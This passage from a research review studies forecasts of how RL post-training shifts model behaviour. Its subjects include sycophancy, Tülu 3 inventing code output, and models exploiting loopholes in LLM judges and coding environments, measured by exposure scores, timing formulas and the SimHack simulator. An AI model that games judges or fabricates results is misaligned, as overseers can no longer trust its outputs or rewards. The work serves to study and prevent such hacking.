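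Some habits became stronger in the later stages and others weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers report that they could not find a simple way to predict these changes before training. They do not report trying a reward-weighted forecast, so their result doesn't show that the covariance method fails. They suggest studying which features the DPO comparison data favour, which would be a step towards such a forecast.

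Their measure also makes prediction harder, because it scores a habit by its rate on prompts with the triggering cue minus its rate on prompts without it. Suppose the habit is giving short answers and the cue is Malay. If short answers rise from 70% to 80% in Malay and from 10% to 30% in English, they have become more common in both languages, but the score has fallen from 60 points to 50. Forecasting the score requires separate covariances for prompts with and without the cue, and the difference between the two can be positive or negative.

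One of their cases allows a rough check. Tülu 3 had learned to write code for a mathematics library it could not run and then invent the output, especially when a problem contained LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. This lowered its accuracy, so a reward for correct answers should discourage it. But the habit persisted through the final stage of training, which included maths problems. The tilt may have been weak, or few training prompts may have triggered the habit. Either way, the developers could not have known from a correct forecast of direction whether the problem would go away.

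### Forecasts made, and forecasts one can reconstruct

The table separates forecasts that researchers made before looking at the outcome from results that only allow a comparison afterwards.

| Study | Quantity used to forecast | Outcome | Agreement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues, best-of-n | Sign of the reward gap | Sycophancy rose on positive-gap prompts and fell on the others | Yes, in direction | Forecast made |
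| Shapira and colleagues, PPO | The same gaps | Sycophancy rose over all prompts | Unclear | Read back only |
| Sharma and colleagues | Change under best-of-n | Mimicry fell under best-of-n and rose in training | No, for mimicry | Read back only |
| Yang, Zehr and colleagues | None | Sycophancy rose in 4 of 9 cases | Untested | Public data would allow a forecast |
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Gold score under best-of-n | Training gained less at equal KL, about the same at equal proxy reward | Depends on the matching | Read back only |
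| Aouad and colleagues | KL budget and number of comparisons | Gold score under best-of-n and the tilt | Close fit | Shape derived in advance, no trained policy |
| Singhal and colleagues | None | RLHF relied heavily on longer responses | Untested | Read back only, given scored samples |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* | RewardBench score | Quality after RLHF | Negative among top reward models | Forecast of ranking, not of a feature |
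| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | Quality under best-of-n and PPO | Strong for best-of-n, weaker for PPO | Forecast of ranking, not of a feature |
| Murray and colleagues | No working scheme found | Habits changed in both directions | None to assess | No reward-weighted forecast reported |

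## How forecasts compared with reinforcement learning on group-normalised rewards

Much recent reinforcement learning uses GRPO or a close variant, with rewards from tests, answer checkers or language-model judges. In 2026 three teams forecast the results of such runs and compared their forecasts with what happened. Some forecasts gave the direction in which a behaviour would change, some gave the order in which behaviours would spread, and others gave the timing or size of a change. Direction and order are easier to forecast because neither requires knowing how fast the model learns.

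### Reward gains and misbehaviours at Reflection

Reflection ran the largest test, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The reward had several components, each with a different goal, such as accuracy or following instructions. Reflection fitted its learning constant, κη, on one completed run. It then used the spread of rewards within groups before training to forecast how much each component would rise in other runs. Across 318 runs, the forecast and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79.

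As a baseline, Reflection used the pass@k ceiling, which is the reward the model would earn if it always gave the best of k attempts. The ceiling's correlation with the actual gains was 0.46. The ceiling can differ from the forecast of Reflection's equation. Suppose every prompt for one component has a pass rate of 50%, while for a second component, half the prompts have a pass rate of 5% and the other half 95%. Both components have a mean reward of 0.5 and a pass@64 ceiling close to 1, so the ceiling implies about the same gain for each. But the average standard deviation within a group is 0.50 for the first and 0.22 for the second, so the equation forecasts that the first component's reward will initially rise more than twice as fast.

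A correlation of 0.79 is impressive for a formula with one fitted constant, but correlation is a poor measure of the size of the errors, since doubling every forecast would leave it unchanged. Reflection also gives a single correlation for all the components together, which could be high because some components always gain more than others. The equation's lead over the ceiling may come partly from using the length of each run, which the ceiling does not take as an input. The forecasts here are also of the reward itself, which training is designed to raise. Side effects such as goblin mentions are harder to forecast because even their direction is unknown in advance.

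Reflection's other test did cover side effects, using the same constant and measurements from before training to forecast how common several misbehaviours would become under different reward functions. Reflection reports that the equation predicted whether each misbehaviour would become more or less common. Changing the reward while keeping the same starting model is a good design, because a forecast based only on starting prevalence would be the same for every reward.

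However, the evidence is weaker than for the reward gains. Reflection plots the observed rates against a band of one standard error around the forecast, but does not report in the text how often they fell within it or the average error. It also chose some of the reward changes to suppress these misbehaviours. Penalising a behaviour usually makes it rarer, so some of these results were predictable without an equation. Finally, Reflection tested its own method on its own model, so the forecasts need an independent check.

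### Which loophole a model exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested ranking in much more detail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems, with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept responses that make no real attempt at the problem. Lyu and colleagues asked which of 14 known patterns of this kind the model would exploit first.

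Their forecast uses two measurements. The propensity, p, is the share of the starting model's responses that show the pattern. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Multiplying the two by the number of responses per training step gives the exposure:

exposure = 256 · p · FPR.

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses in the first step that show the pattern. For example, a pattern with a propensity of 2.1% and an FPR of 61% has an exposure of 3.3, and one with a propensity of 0.6% and an FPR of 90% has an exposure of 1.4.

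Exposure is closely related to the covariance. If the judge accepts a share q₀ of all the starting model's responses, then E₀[fr] is p · FPR and E₀[f] · E₀[r] is p · q₀, so

Cov(f, r) = p · (FPR − q₀).

Exposure does not subtract q₀. Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that subtracts q₀ and divides by the standard deviation of the reward, √(q₀(1 − q₀)). They call this the expected-advantage score. It is the first-order forecast for group-normalised rewards, calculated from pooled responses instead of prompt by prompt.

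The unmodified model produced the patterns too rarely for the experiment. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses showed any of them, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all 19. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with examples of each pattern. They rotated these percentages across three starting checkpoints, so that every pattern appeared at every percentage and a judge's tendency to accept a pattern was unrelated to how often the model produced it.

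The researchers then measured each propensity from 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number a training run generates, and ran GRPO for 300 steps. The 36 main runs used seven judges, three of which were used only to test whether the results carried over. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and were approved by the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs.

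| Score | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern top, out of 12 | AUROC in the 24 runs with the four core judges |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Expected advantage | 12 | 0.993 |
| FPR alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The values in the table are high partly because the task is easy. Only nine of the 336 combinations of run and pattern across the 24 runs were exploited, and some judges almost never accept many of the patterns. Picking the first exploited pattern is a harder test, and it shows a much clearer difference between exposure and FPR.

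In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest FPR. Both factors mattered partly because the seeded doses covered only a 13-fold range. In an unseeded model, propensities could differ by factors of thousands, and propensity alone might be a better guide than it was here.

The AUROC below 0.5 for accuracy suggests that judges should not be chosen on accuracy alone. One judge graded 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers correctly, and another graded 93.3% correctly. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge was worse at rejecting the patterns used to exploit judges, which were too rare among ordinary answers to affect its accuracy.

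### Forecasts recorded before training

Lyu and colleagues recorded ten further forecasts before the runs began. For four of these, they repeated earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a loophole. They chose runs in which exposure and FPR predicted different patterns. Exposure was right in three of the four and FPR in none.

Two of these three successes are less informative than they look. In those runs, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, which the model had not exploited first in the original run, and the model exploited the same pattern as before. A developer who fixes the loophole that fools the judge most often may therefore not change the outcome. Blocking the pattern that the model had exploited first only delayed exploitation, by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

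In the fourth run, the forecast was wrong about a pattern that had the highest exposure but did not spread. The judge accepted this pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the model's responses in general, so its covariance with the reward was close to zero. The expected-advantage score avoided that mistake but wrongly put the pattern that did spread in second place.

For the other six forecasts, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. One pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher FPR. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the model would exploit first in all six runs, while FPR alone would have been wrong in four and propensity alone in two.

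Random guessing between two patterns would be right in all six runs with a probability of 1 in 64. But the six runs used only three combinations of judge and patterns, with two runs each. If runs with the same combination always turn out alike, that probability rises to 1 in 8. The higher exposure was also 2.3 to 3.8 times the lower one, so none of the forecasts compared patterns with similar exposures.

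### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

Lyu and colleagues divided their problems into a hard pool, on which the original model was right 17% of the time, and an easy pool, on which it was right 76% of the time. On hard problems, exposure also predicted well whether the model would exploit anything at all. The model did so in 12 of the 13 seeded runs in which some pattern had an exposure of at least 1.92, and in none of the eight runs with lower exposure. This threshold came from the results with the four core judges, but it also correctly predicted the outcome of eight of the nine runs with the other three.

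On easy problems, the model did not exploit even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4. In each of twelve pairs of runs, the only difference was whether the model trained on easy or hard problems. In seven pairs, the model exploited a pattern only on the hard problems, and in the other five it exploited no pattern in either run.

The covariance explains the difference between the pools. In the first ten steps, the judges that proved vulnerable accepted about 21% of all responses to hard problems and 64% of those to easy ones. A pattern with an FPR of 61% therefore has a covariance of 0.40p on hard problems and −0.03p on easy ones, so it should spread on the hard problems and slowly fade on the easy ones. Exposure cannot explain this difference because it is the same on both.

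Group normalisation adds to the effect, because an accepted response has a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. The advantage was between 1.7 and 2.0 on hard problems and between 0.7 and 0.8 on easy ones, so each accepted exploit pushed the model about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, and no run separated the effect of source from that of difficulty.

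The expected-advantage score includes both effects, and its AUROC was higher mostly because it gave lower scores to patterns on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues treat it as a secondary analysis, so it is worth testing again. It requires no extra samples, because the responses used to measure propensity also show how often the judge accepts the model's answers.

### Later takeovers

Exposure predicted only the first exploited pattern. In six runs another pattern spread afterwards, and in three of the two-pattern runs it had replaced the first one by step 300. Before training, the later patterns in these three runs had exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, lower than that of any pattern exploited in the main runs.

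In all six cases the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the earlier one. If a pattern with an FPR of 61% comes to fill most of the model's responses, the average acceptance rate also approaches 61%, and the pattern loses most of its advantage. A pattern with an FPR of 90% still has an advantage, and will spread if the model continues to produce it. In one run, the pattern with the higher FPR had already disappeared from the model's outputs, so the first pattern stayed in place.

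These takeovers show how a covariance can go out of date. A high propensity gives a pattern an early lead, but the judge's preferences matter more as training continues. A forecaster predicting the end of a long run should therefore not dismiss a pattern with a high FPR just because it is rare at the start.

### When exploitation begins

Lyu and colleagues also forecast timing. They fitted the step at which exploitation began in the 12 main runs and found approximately

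step = 281 / exposure^1.03.

For an exposure of 3.3, the formula forecasts that exploitation will begin at step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153. In the run with that forecast, it began at step 60. Exploitation began within the window in all nine runs where the forecast pattern was correct, but the windows are wide, with the last step about 3.5 times the first. In the six two-pattern runs, which used a different seeding scheme, exploitation always began earlier than forecast, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step.

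An exponent close to 1 means that halving the exposure roughly doubles the wait. Ordinary gradient steps should behave this way, since they take about ten times as long to spread a feature that is ten times rarer. Under a steady tilt, the wait would instead be proportional to log(1/p) divided by the reward gap. Lyu and colleagues calculated a waiting time of that form, and its rank correlation with the actual starting steps was 0.73, weaker than the −0.84 for exposure. With only 14 cases of exploitation, this is weak evidence for the gradient equation over the steady tilt, but direct comparisons of the two are rare.

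The fit also suggests a wait of about 11,000 steps without seeding, where the natural exposure is at most 0.03, if the formula still holds so far outside the data. As expected, the three unseeded control runs of 300 steps had no exploitation. But this doesn't show that a longer run would be safe, and a larger model might produce patterns outside the 14 that the detectors cover.

### The same starting model under different recipes

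The timing formula worked with a fixed training recipe. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show for coding problems that the starting model alone is not enough to forecast the timing when the recipe changes. Their training environments contained loopholes that let a model earn full reward without solving the problem. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploit a loophole.

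Even with the same starting model, changing the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt or the learning rate greatly changed when the onset came. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training could also take longer to reach the onset. The results on judges are consistent with this because Lyu and colleagues kept the learning rate, group size and number of prompts per step the same in every run, so exposure could be used to rank the waiting times without accounting for the training settings.

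Deng and colleagues forecast the onset with a simulator, also called SimHack, which works as follows.

1. Sample responses from the starting model and estimate, for each training prompt, the probabilities of a correct response, an exploit and anything else.
2. Take the next prompts in the planned order and draw the planned number of simulated responses to each.
3. Normalise the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
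4. Raise or lower the probabilities on every prompt, using effects learned from earlier training runs.
5. Repeat until the end of the planned run, and simulate the whole run 100 times to get a range of onsets.

In the fourth step, an exploit that earns a high reward on one prompt can make exploits more likely on others. The simulator's estimate of this spillover comes from the earlier runs, which Deng and colleagues call reference runs. For the main test, they fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model.

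| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The simulation did better than the real runs, probably because onsets vary so much between runs of the same recipe that the median of five is noisy, whereas the simulator can average out the randomness over 100 simulations. A larger number of real runs should eventually do better.

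The simulator's average error of 11.3% slightly understates its typical error because it includes the recipe with the lowest learning rate, where both methods had zero error. Hacking probably never reached 50% with that recipe, and the scoring assigns the final step to any run without an onset, so the predicted and actual onsets would match. Without that recipe, the average error rises to 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs. The simulator's errors on the remaining seven recipes ranged from 8% to 19%.

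Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to pick four promising prompt orders, which they tested in real training alongside four standard orders. On average, the onset came 96.6% later with the chosen orders than with the standard ones, even though the prompts were the same. A forecast based only on the average covariance over the training set could not have distinguished these orders.

Two of their other findings fit the mechanisms described earlier. The onset came earlier when training started with easy problems than it did under many of the alternatives. They suggest this is because correct answers are rare on the hard problems that come last, so they compete less with exploits. The onset also tended to come earlier with more responses per prompt. If 1% of responses to a prompt exploit the loophole, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one exploit, and a group of 64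 has a 47% chance.

The simulator needs many more than a few hundred samples. Deng and colleagues drew about a million responses, 1,024 for each of 992 prompts, to estimate the starting probabilities. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method saves compute only when a developer wants to compare several recipes. The reference runs must also use the same pool of prompts and contain the same loophole as the run being forecast, so the simulator can forecast how fast a known exploit will spread but can't discover a new one.

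### How much there is to forecast

These tests all involve behaviours that the reward directly favoured or penalised. Most of a model's other behaviours may hardly change. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and coding, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. They then measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and sycophancy. The table covers 60 combinations of model and metric, each averaged over maths and coding.

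| | RLVR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 1.53 points | 4.96 points |
| Shifted | 3 | 18 |
| Equivalent to the starting model, within 5 points | 47 | 32 |
| Undecided | 10 | 10 |

Predicting no change gives an average error of 1.53 points. An error that small is hard to improve on and often hard to measure. If a model refuses half of 400 harmful requests before training, the difference between its refusal rates before and after training has a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

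The tilt also predicts no change here, because the alignment tests use prompts that were not in the training set. This prediction was good for most combinations, which suggests that spillover from a clean, narrow reward is often small. It failed only for Llama-3.1-8B, which produced all three shifted results. That model became better at resisting attempts to bypass its refusals and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also gave more made-up answers. Elcock and colleagues note that its starting scores on these metrics were unusual.

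The KL penalty probably doesn't explain the small changes by itself. Its coefficient was 0.005, which corresponds to a tilt strength of 200 before any rescaling of the rewards. At that strength, the ideal optimum would almost never give a wrong answer to a problem the starting model can solve. In supervised fine-tuning, raising a penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 did reduce the average change, from 4.68 to 2.29 points in a comparison of two of the models, but Elcock and colleagues conclude that RLVR still preserved alignment better.

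The averages could hide larger effects, because a rise after maths training and a fall after coding training would partly cancel. Elcock and colleagues also ran each combination of model, method and task only once, for at most 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Their results provide little evidence about longer runs or rewards with loopholes. They are compatible with Reflection's observation that a behaviour's prevalence can change dramatically, because Reflection trained on rewards aimed at the model's general behaviour.

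### Whether sharpening is enough

Another simple baseline ignores the reward and assumes that training makes the starting model's most likely responses even more likely. The trained policy would then be proportional to π0 raised to a power α greater than 1, which is a tilt of strength α − 1 with log π0 in place of the reward. If this baseline fitted well, a forecaster would need samples from the starting model but no rewards.

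*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models trained from scratch to play chess. A chess position has few legal moves, so the researchers could compare the probability of every move before and after reinforcement learning. The models wrote out possible continuations before choosing a move, and the researchers averaged the move probabilities over 128 of these reasoning traces per puzzle.

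On average, training sharpened the starting policy, and the best-fitting power increased as it progressed. But a single power fit the changes only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied substantially between positions.

Sharpening is not enough when the model's most likely move is wrong. Suppose that in one position it gives a wrong move a probability of 60%, another wrong move 30% and the correct move 10%.

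| Move | Before training | Sharpened with α = 2 | Tilted by the reward with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite, wrong | 60% | 78% | 37% |
| Second choice, wrong | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Correct | 10% | 2% | 45% |

When the model already prefers the correct move, sharpening and tilting both make that move more likely. When it prefers a wrong move, sharpening makes the wrong move more likely, while tilting makes the correct one more likely. Shen and colleagues found both kinds of change on hard puzzles. Training moved some correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, as a reward tilt can do. On other puzzles, it strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred, and the correct move stayed outside the top three. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly.

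A reward tilt cannot make a wrong move more likely in this setting, because wrong moves earn nothing. The wrong moves that became more likely must therefore reflect something the tilt leaves out, such as changes to shared parameters from training on other puzzles. A reward-based forecast should do better than sharpening, but these results suggest it would still predict the wrong direction of change on some of the hardest prompts. Shen and colleagues did not test a reward-weighted forecast, and they fitted the power to a single model with 50 million parameters.

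The same study also forecast the level of performance after training. A formula based on model size, the amount of pre-training data and the compute spent on reinforcement learning predicted the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt. When the researchers predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to nearly 5 points when they left out every run of the largest model. The formula predicted the level of performance accurately, but it relies on dozens of similar runs and covers only success on the task.

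### Direction, ranking, timing and size

| Kind of forecast | Best evidence | What it required besides samples and rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Reflection's forecasts of misbehaviours under different rewards | Nothing | No published hit rate |
| Ranking | Exposure named the first loophole in 12 of 12 main runs and 9 of 10 recorded in advance | Nothing | Seeded patterns in one small model |
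| Timing | Nine of nine starts within wide windows, and an average error of 11.3% across recipes | Earlier runs in the same environment | Known exploits only |
| Size | A correlation of 0.79 with reward gains across 318 runs | One completed run | Concerns the reward, and gives no average error |

The evidence that forecasts can predict the size of a change is weakest for the features that developers most want to know about. For features other than the reward or success on the task, none of these studies reports the error, in percentage points, of a forecast from base-model samples after GRPO training. Such a test may soon be possible, because Deng and colleagues plan to release the responses, rewards and behaviour labels from 325 runs. A forecaster could label further features in the early responses, calculate their covariances with the reward, and compare the forecasts with the responses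 from the end of each run.
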